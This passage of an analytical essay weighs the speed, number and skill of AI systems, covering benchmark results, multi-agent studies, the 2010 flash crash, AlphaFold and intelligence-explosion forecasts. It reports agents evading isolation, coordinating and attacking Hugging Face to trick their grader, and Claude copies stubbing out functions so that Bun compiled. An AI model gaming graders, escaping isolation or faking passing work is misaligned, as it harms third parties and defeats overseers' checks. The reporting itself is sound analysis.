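Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much performance can depend on memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The non-profit ARC Prize, which created the games, published two scores for Astra on the same day, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the difference. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other set-up, which uses features designed by OpenAI, it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long records into shorter ones, and its best score was 99.9%.

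On the games that Astra solved in both set-ups, it finished about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its reasoning, presumably because it didn't have to rediscover what it had already worked out. ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. With notes alone, more reasoning generally helped, and the score rose from 35.2% with none to 62.7% with the maximum. Keeping its earlier work helped more than extra reasoning in these games, since Astra then scored 96.7% even with this setting at "none".

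Lawrence suggests that limited capacity forces a mind to form compact models. The standard set-up did force Astra to be brief, and it invented a precise shorthand for the rules and objects of each game. But it played better when more of its earlier reasoning was available. Astra had learned to simplify during training, and after that, forgetting mostly made its play worse.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was kept. Models therefore have to be compared in the same set-up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the standard set-up. Astra's score in that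 set-up was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's and can't be due to the memory features.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with people, by counting moves instead of minutes. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A player can think for an hour before each move and still do well, so the comparison measures how efficiently a player learns from experience, not serial speed.

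### People and machines on the same clock

In experiments with equal time limits, AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps, have not been ahead of people under every limit. If they simply did what people do but faster, they would be ahead until both ran out of improvements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave people and agents the same seven research tasks in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues report 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

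With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, which both sides could divide among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained much less from extra time. In the earlier notation, where *q(t)* is the quality of work done in time *t*, the agents' curve rose quickly and then flattened, unlike the curve of a person with a higher *k*.

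*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, found a similar reversal when a model and people tried to reproduce the results of published AI research from scratch. OpenAI's o1 model was ahead of people with doctoral training in the early hours, but they overtook it after about a day. After 48 hours, the people had scored 41.4% and the model 26.6% on the three papers used in the comparison.

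These results describe models from 2024, and the crossing point has probably moved. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models benefit more from large budgets, and one of Astra's proofs took 41 hours of work. On shorter tasks, machines had already passed the best people by September 2025, when an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of a university programming contest and the best human team solved 11. The system had the same five-hour limit as the students, but not necessarily the same amount of processing, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, while each student team has three people and one computer.

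METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, sounds like a measure of speed but isn't one. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They work it out as follows:

1. Skilled people do a range of tasks, and the researchers record how long each takes.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. The researchers fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the human time rises.
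4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A system with a time horizon of four hours can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, whether it finishes them in five minutes or five days. Running it on chips twice as fast would not change its horizon, unless a deadline had been cutting it off. The time horizon therefore measures task mastery, using human time as a rough scale of difficulty. The scale is imperfect, since some tasks take people a long time only because they involve a lot of reading or typing, which may be the easiest part for a machine.

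### One agent or several

Teams of agents have to coordinate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team in 260 experiments, using nine models and six kinds of task. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and the system combines their answers. A *centralised* team has a coordinator that assigns and checks work, a *decentralised* team lets its members discuss the task, and a *hybrid* team has both a coordinator and discussion. The researchers gave each team about the same total budget as the single agent, so each team member could do less than the single agent.

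| Task | Single agent's average score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 81% better | 57% better |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 39% worse | 70% worse |

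The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these jobs in turn and often used up its processing budget before it had looked widely enough.

In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, for instance, an agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took only a moment and everyone could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about a task that one agent could finish in three turns.

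Teams also need a way to catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams multiplied errors about 17 times as they passed into the final result, while centralised teams, whose coordinator could reject bad work, multiplied them about four times. The benefits of a team tended to disappear once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to improve. Their statistical model used these patterns to pick the best arrangement in 87% of new cases, but it accounted for less than 40% of the variation in scores. It is therefore better at choosing a kind of team than at predicting how well the team will do.

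*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports similar results for questions that require several linked facts. When a single agent and a team could use the same number of tokens for thinking, the single agent did at least as well, unless it had trouble using the information it was given. So the gains in many earlier reports of successful teams may have come from using more tokens. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) therefore argues that, for agents that serve users, anyone who proposes a team should have to show that it works better.

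Giving a team and a single agent equal budgets is the right way to test whether teamwork itself improves the result, but it leaves out two reasons for using a team. Someone with enough money can give ten agents ten times the budget of one, and agents working in parallel can finish sooner, even if their answer is no better. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested also had at most four working agents, so the results are a weak guide to systems with hundreds or thousands.

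## What fast and numerous systems have done in practice

Far larger groups of programs have run outside the laboratory for years. Some of the oldest are in the stock market, where most programs are much faster than people but not intelligent.

### A fast and simple seller

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The second report in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), published that September by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, concluded that one large sale had set off the crash. An investor sold 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,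 regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

A person could follow this rule with a pocket calculator. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If panic pushes the volume to 100,000, it sells 9,000, even if the price is collapsing because hardly anyone wants to buy. Fast trading firms were also buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The regulators concluded that high volume doesn't reliably show that a market has enough willing buyers.

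The same investor had made a similar sale some months earlier. According to the official summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, so the sale in May was at least fifteen times faster. Comparing the two sales is only a rough test of the effect of speed, because the earlier sale also used better rules, which took account of price and time, and the market was already nervous on 6 May. The recovery began after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. That gave people little time to react, but selling eased and buyers came back.

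The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues looked for much shorter crashes in share prices recorded to the millisecond between 2006 and 2011. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of a paper they published in 2013, counts a price move as extreme if the price changes at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8% in total. The researchers found 18,520 such moves that lasted less than a second and a half, or more than ten per trading day. Crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds, about the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that she is in trouble, were especially common. The researchers think that at these speeds the market changes from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone.

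Speed may do more to explain why nobody can stop a sudden price move than why the move happens. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared several years of American share prices and found that the dominant factor in such moves is liquidity, meaning how much other traders are ready to buy or sell near the current price. When there are few offers, a badly judged order moves the price a long way whether it arrives in a millisecond or an hour, but someone might cancel it if there is an hour to do so.

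These programs were dangerous because people had connected them directly to the market and let them spend enormous sums. None of them needed any information about the companies whose shares they traded.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose shapes had been measured but not published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years for a single protein. DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of the people behind AlphaFold shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

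The release also depended on speed, because a program that needed a month for each protein could not have covered 200 million of them. Biologists could already predict protein shapes faster than they could determine them in the laboratory, but the predictions were often too inaccurate to use. AlphaFold's main advance was its accuracy, and its speed then made accurate predictions available for almost every known protein.

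Hardly anyone responded to AlphaFold by warning that it might escape human control. A likely reason is that it returns a shape and stops. A biologist then decides what to do with the prediction, usually over weeks, and a wrong one wastes some laboratory time. AlphaFold is also a savant, which is why Genewein and colleagues don't count it as a superintelligence, but narrowness can't be the whole explanation, since the program that sold futures in 2010 was far narrower. People do worry that biological AI tools could help someone design a harmful protein, but that person would choose the goal and carry out the plan.

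### Seven hundred attackers

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were both skilled and numerous. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a set of computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 communicated despite this. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and their goal was to trick the automated grader into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

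If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. In practice, at least two did. One board became the main one, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours of its first message.

The agents also divided up the work. One became the chief organiser, complained that too many others were duplicating their efforts, and sent out hundreds of assignments. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this organiser, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the rest could learn from. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The group did much better than most of the small teams in controlled experiments, but nobody compared it with a single agent that had the same total budget.

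But hundreds of agents failed to correct a mistake they all shared. They worked out quite early which answers the grader would accept, yet didn't submit them because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained the answers. They spent days looking for ways around this check, which METR believes OpenAI had never put in place.

It is hard to say how skilled the agents had to be, because METR had no group of much weaker models to compare them with. A thousand such models would presumably have filled the board with noise. METR's evidence also has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand very long records to examine, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Reading the whole board at one minute per message would take a person about 29 working weeks, so the scale that helped the agents also made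 it harder for people to find out what the agents had done.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Groups of agents can do useful work too. Bun is a program that developers use to run software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies working at the peak and a bill of about $165,000 at public prices. (Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and he works there.)

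He thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each engineer works 230 days a year, we can compare the two kinds of labour:

3 engineers × 230 days = 690 days

64 copies × 11 days = 704 days

If all 64 copies worked throughout and Sumner's guess is right, each copy got about as much done in 24 hours as an engineer would in eight. The number of copies and their longer hours could then account for the whole gain, without any copy being better than a good engineer or getting more done per hour.

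The copies wrote extremely fast. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate they could have written the million or so lines of the final version in 13 hours. But none of the code worked at that point. The copies spent the remaining days fixing about 16,000 errors that the compiler found and then working on the tests that the new program failed. Even at the start, most of the copies weren't writing new code, because each one that was had at least two others checking its work for mistakes.

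The project nearly failed in its first minutes because the copies shared their working files and began to undo one another's changes, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He noticed and changed their instructions. Gergely, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely good set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on an uncertain result.

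Bun was also unusually easy to divide. The old program already determined what each of its 1,448 files had to do, and a set of tests with more than a million checks could show whether the new one did the same. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) questions how far those tests can be trusted, asking why the old code had so many bugs if the tests are good enough to justify trusting a million lines that no person has reviewed. Kelley created Zig and is on very bad terms with Sumner, but the question is fair, since tests only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced and says his team has fixed them all.

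The new version works in practice. Claude Code has run on it since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by examining the copy on his computer. The first stable release took much longer than the translation. Sumner's team announced it in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August, 14 weeks after he accepted the new code. The team had missed a series of release dates by then, which Piirainen lists in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The release also contained many new features and thousands of other fixes, so the translation may not have caused the delay.

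### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model that it hadn't released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published what it considered significant. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service that anyone can pay for.

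These results are better evidence of skill than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which took thousands of agents. If one agent can settle a problem that has been open for decades, with three hours of fairly ordinary computing, then the number of agents doesn't explain the success. Scale still affected how many problems OpenAI could try. It published roughly one group of results for every eleven problems, so if it had tried only ten problems instead of 4,000, it might have had nothing to publish.

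All this assumes that the proofs are correct. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but they are only the ones in which OpenAI's own audit quickly found faults. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company told Retraction Watch it had published about half of the results without full verification. As of early December, nobody seems to have published how many of the results had passed an independent check.

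Checking is slow because people have to do much of it. If a mathematician needed a month for each manuscript, the whole set would take 60 years of work. Some may take longer because they are hard to understand. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

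Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean that a computer can check, but people still need to read both versions to see whether they match. In another study published on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. Later that month OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematics behind particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

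### More code, but not many more programs

Software companies have run into the same difficulty with checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examines a firm that told its developers to double their output. Ten months later, in April 2026, the number of pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for approval) per developer had nearly doubled. The extra pull requests were larger than usual, so the developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

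Each person approving changes had to handle about twice as many. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The code may have been fine, or the reviewers may not have had time to read it. Developers in the study also chose how much to use AI, so those who gained most might have improved without it.

A firm that doubles its pull requests may not double its output of useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. With all the tools together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. A developer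 who used to save 100 changes and make ten releases would now save 280 changes and make 13 releases, so the number of changes behind each release would more than double.

Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because people have limited time for apps and could be using better ones for the same amount of time. Some of the extra projects may also reach users later.

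Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the work people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. Roughly, this means that if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of human work. AI therefore complements human effort more than it replaces it, and adding more AI doesn't help much if the amount of human effort stays the same.

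### Everything improved at once

Demirer and colleagues give separate figures for three generations of coding tools. Tools that suggest the next few words or lines raised coding activity by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. The newer tools wrote better code, wrote more of it at a time and needed less supervision. These changes came together, and any of them could have caused the increase, so we can't tell from such cases which capacity mattered most.

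The same is true of most recent cases. Anthropic's newest model wrote Bun's new code, and it was also cheap and fast enough to run as 64 copies. The table's second column gives a judgement about each case, and the third gives a comparison that could test it.

| Case | What seems to have mattered most | A comparison that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Speed, with very little skill | The same sale under the same rule, spread over a day |
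| AlphaFold | Mastery of one task | Programs that are just as fast but less accurate |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Numbers, among agents with enough skill | The same agents without a message board, and weaker agents with one |
| Translation of Bun | Numbers, with enough skill and good tests | One copy working for two years, and an older model with 64 copies |
| 722 manuscripts | Skill at each problem, and scale in how many it tried | An older model with a much larger budget for each problem |

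Only AlphaFold can be roughly compared with less capable systems, because older and less accurate programs had existed for years and had far less effect. In mathematics, the repeated attempts at Erdős's problems come fairly close to such a comparison, but they used the best model the public could buy, so they are weak evidence of what an older model could do with more money.

Known cases are also an unusual sample. The public hears about 700 agents that attack a company, or 64 that rewrite a famous program, but much less about groups of the same size that spend a week interfering with one another's work. For every project like Bun, there may be several unpublicized failures. We don't know how many, so we can't estimate how often large groups of skilled agents succeed.

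## How forecasting models weigh speed, numbers and skill

Forecasters of AI progress have to make assumptions about what large groups of skilled agents could achieve. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing kinds of system, inventing a new kind, running very large groups of agents, and using AI to improve AI. They say these could all happen at once, and they leave open how much various frictions would slow each one. Most models of AI-driven research cover the fourth route. To calculate anything with these models, forecasters have to express speed, numbers and skill in the same unit.

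### Counting in human researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure "AI research effort" as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as all the AI systems running at the time. In early 2025 they estimated that it was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI was growing 2.5-fold and the number of equally good copies that a given amount of computing power could run was growing tenfold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

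The claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort is based on yearly percentage increases of 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) for AI and 4% for humans. This exaggerates the gap, though it is still enormous. At those rates, AI effort doubles roughly every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use all the extra computing power to run more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that they could instead run fewer, smarter models or give each copy more time to reason, and that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold improvement might achieve. It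 could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and the median one. The extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which presumably leaves a factor of 250 for skill.

Many formal models leave out improvements in skill. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that they usually start with an AI that does research as well as a human and measure only how efficiently it runs. Greater efficiency yields more AI labour from the same chips, and that labour finds further efficiencies. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the amount of labour grows but no researcher in the model becomes more intelligent. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since the AI could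 also work on improving its intelligence.

### A thousand times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If they think a thousand times faster, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the experiments still take 20 days. The whole project goes only about five times faster:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 5

Most of this gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, which cuts the project to 28 days. Going from ten times to a thousand times faster saves another eight days, and going from a thousand to a million saves two hours. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about computers with many processors.

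Once thinking is fast, the only way to save much more time is to spend less of it waiting for experiments. Halving the wait would cut the project to ten days. The researchers might do this by planning better so that they need fewer experiments, or by running more at once if they had the equipment. The 80 to 20 split describes how people do the project now, when their own time is scarce, and very fast researchers would probably organise it differently.

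### A million copies

Adding copies causes a different kind of loss, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". To account for it, their models raise the number of researchers to a power, λ (lambda), which is usually below 1. If λ is ½, the model takes the square root, so a million copies count as a thousand.

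| Increase in researchers | Counts as, if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, which they consider conservative. The figure comes from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues on human research, and there is some evidence that λ is above 0.5. But λ may be different for AI systems. If the most able people become researchers first, a growing field has to hire less able ones, and this looks like a loss from working in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper in which Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent loss to this decline in ability. The thousandth copy of an AI is as able as the first, so λ could be closer to 1. But copies also share the same blind spots, which could push λ down.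 Small teams of agents do much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others, so using one value of λ for all research is crude.

The penalty shouldn't apply to serial speed, because a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't get in anyone's way. With a square-root penalty, making every researcher a thousand times faster therefore helps as much as having a million times as many researchers, at least until they have to wait for experiments. A model that converts speed into extra researchers before applying the penalty underestimates the benefit of speed. In Greenblatt's example, a thousand times as many copies at four times the speed should count as about 126 times the research effort (√1,000 × 4), before any gain in skill. Treating them as 4,000 times as many researchers gives only about 63 times the effort (√4,000).

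Models also allow for ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at roughly the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the two losses in one formula:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, *α* is a constant, and β (beta) determines how quickly further progress gets harder. They set β at 2.4, so that 4% more researchers a year produce technological growth of 1.25% a year. They then work out how much research effort would produce a century of progress in ten years:

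1. To make technology advance ten times faster at once, research effort has to rise by 10^(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 21.5 times.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade.
3. Together, these come to about 620 times.

In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems collectively match human researchers, which would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress. With λ at ½, and β adjusted to fit the same history, the requirement rises only from about 620 to about 2,900. The exact penalty for working in parallel therefore hardly affects their conclusion, but they also assume that more thinking can keep substituting for everything else research needs.

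### Better researchers and shorter paths

Using researchers as the unit of measurement also hides differences in how people approach a problem. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that small differences in skill compound. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as a colleague's, and each step takes her twice as long, she needs four times as long to finish. Large projects have plans within plans, so a worker who was half as efficient at each of five levels would take 32 times as long.

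The essay illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour. How far does the fly go before they meet? Someone could add up every leg of its journey (12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on), but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A well-known story suggests that John von Neumann could calculate fast enough not to need this shortcut. He gave the answer immediately, and when the disappointed questioner said he must have known the trick, he replied that he had simply added up the series.

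The essay leaves open whether a superintelligence would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The advantage would be small if each breakthrough depends on finishing routine work first, but much larger if researchers often miss breakthroughs they could have made with existing data. The essay's best example of a breakthrough that could have been missed is Einstein's general relativity, which the observations of his time didn't require and which others might not have found until much later. But a million Einsteins on one project would inevitably spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

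Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate how many extra copies of a model would match a gain in skill. They measure skill with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. From earlier research on how far extra computing at answering time can replace extra training, they infer that one more point on the index is worth roughly 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, one copy of the newer model would be worth about 11 to 120 copies of the older one.

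Cunningham and colleagues caution that the rate comes from two old studies of different tasks. The rate also can't hold for problems the older model has no chance of solving.

### Waiting for the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" in a 2008 essay for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have published. Researchers would need to do more experiments, which are slow because living things take time to grow, fall ill and die. In the 100-day project, researchers would then spend far more than 20 days waiting.

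In his essay about a "country of geniuses", Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data and the laws of physics hold progress back. He thinks we should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He expects the returns to be high in biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. For much of that time they were missing the idea, which a better thinker might have had sooner. Even so, Amodei expects his millions of fast geniuses to speed up biology only about tenfold, because he makes a large allowance for delays that thinking can't shorten.

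MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that technological progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for medicine even if it stood still. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think could also spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most informative experiments, or replace some experiments with simulations. To be cautious, they raise the effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about a thousandfold to 10,000-fold. But they simply assume this extra factor of ten, and a multiplier may be the wrong kind of allowance. If experiments set a minimum time, as they do in the 100-day project, more thinking helps only to the extent that it reduces the number of experiments or makes them faster.

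AI research needs experiments too, though they run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. Estimates of how well extra labour can replace experimental computing are inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at and is then held up by the rest. For instance, a program that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that works on it.

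Ord studies the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to design, train and test the next system in each round of self-improvement. He proves that if there is a minimum generation time, AI capability can't reach infinity on a particular date, as it does in some models, however large the improvement in each round. With a minimum of three months, for example, there can be only four rounds a year.

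Ord's proof rules out an infinite result, which hardly anyone expected, but progress could still be extremely fast and the result frightening. If a system started with a capability of 10 on some scale, and each round squared it, it would reach 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and end the year at ten quadrillion.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

All these models depend on how much better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would cause a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same. In their model, this happens if three effects multiply to more than 1:

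return to research × gain in research from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The estimated return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The estimated gain in capability is 6.5 points on Epoch's index for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. For these two effects and the gain in research from each extra point to multiply to more than 1, that last gain has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

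To see whether it is, they take a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025 the benefit was close to zero, and the best models have gained about 16 points since then, which works out at 9% a point. Staff would have to be nearly 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even four times is very probably an overestimate. (The survey accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Claude Opus 4.8, so the two figures don't quite match.)

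The exchange rate between skill and copies allows another rough check. Even at the upper end of that rate, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but it is probably much lower and rising quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

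The 9% estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may well be worth more than earlier ones. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic, which can measure things that outsiders can't, has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Its staff may be merging far more code, but writing code is only part of AI research, and the software studies show how little of such a gain can reach the finished product.

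Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do, as well as at doing it quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. If better researchers choose shorter paths to a result, better choices could matter more than any increase in the amount of code.

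AI agents have been less successful at improving work that people have already refined. Contributors to a public project had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR asked six AI models to improve it further, with up to $10,000 to spend, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. If they are right, early gains from AI research may be a poor guide to later ones.

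A lack of visible acceleration is not very reassuring. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify themselves before progress noticeably speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without this effect, for instance when companies spend more.

Forecasts differ for a fully automated AI laboratory because people would no longer limit how much AI contributes. Forethought's summary of Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 60% chance that an explosion in AI software would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into the same time. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

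### Forecasts of different things

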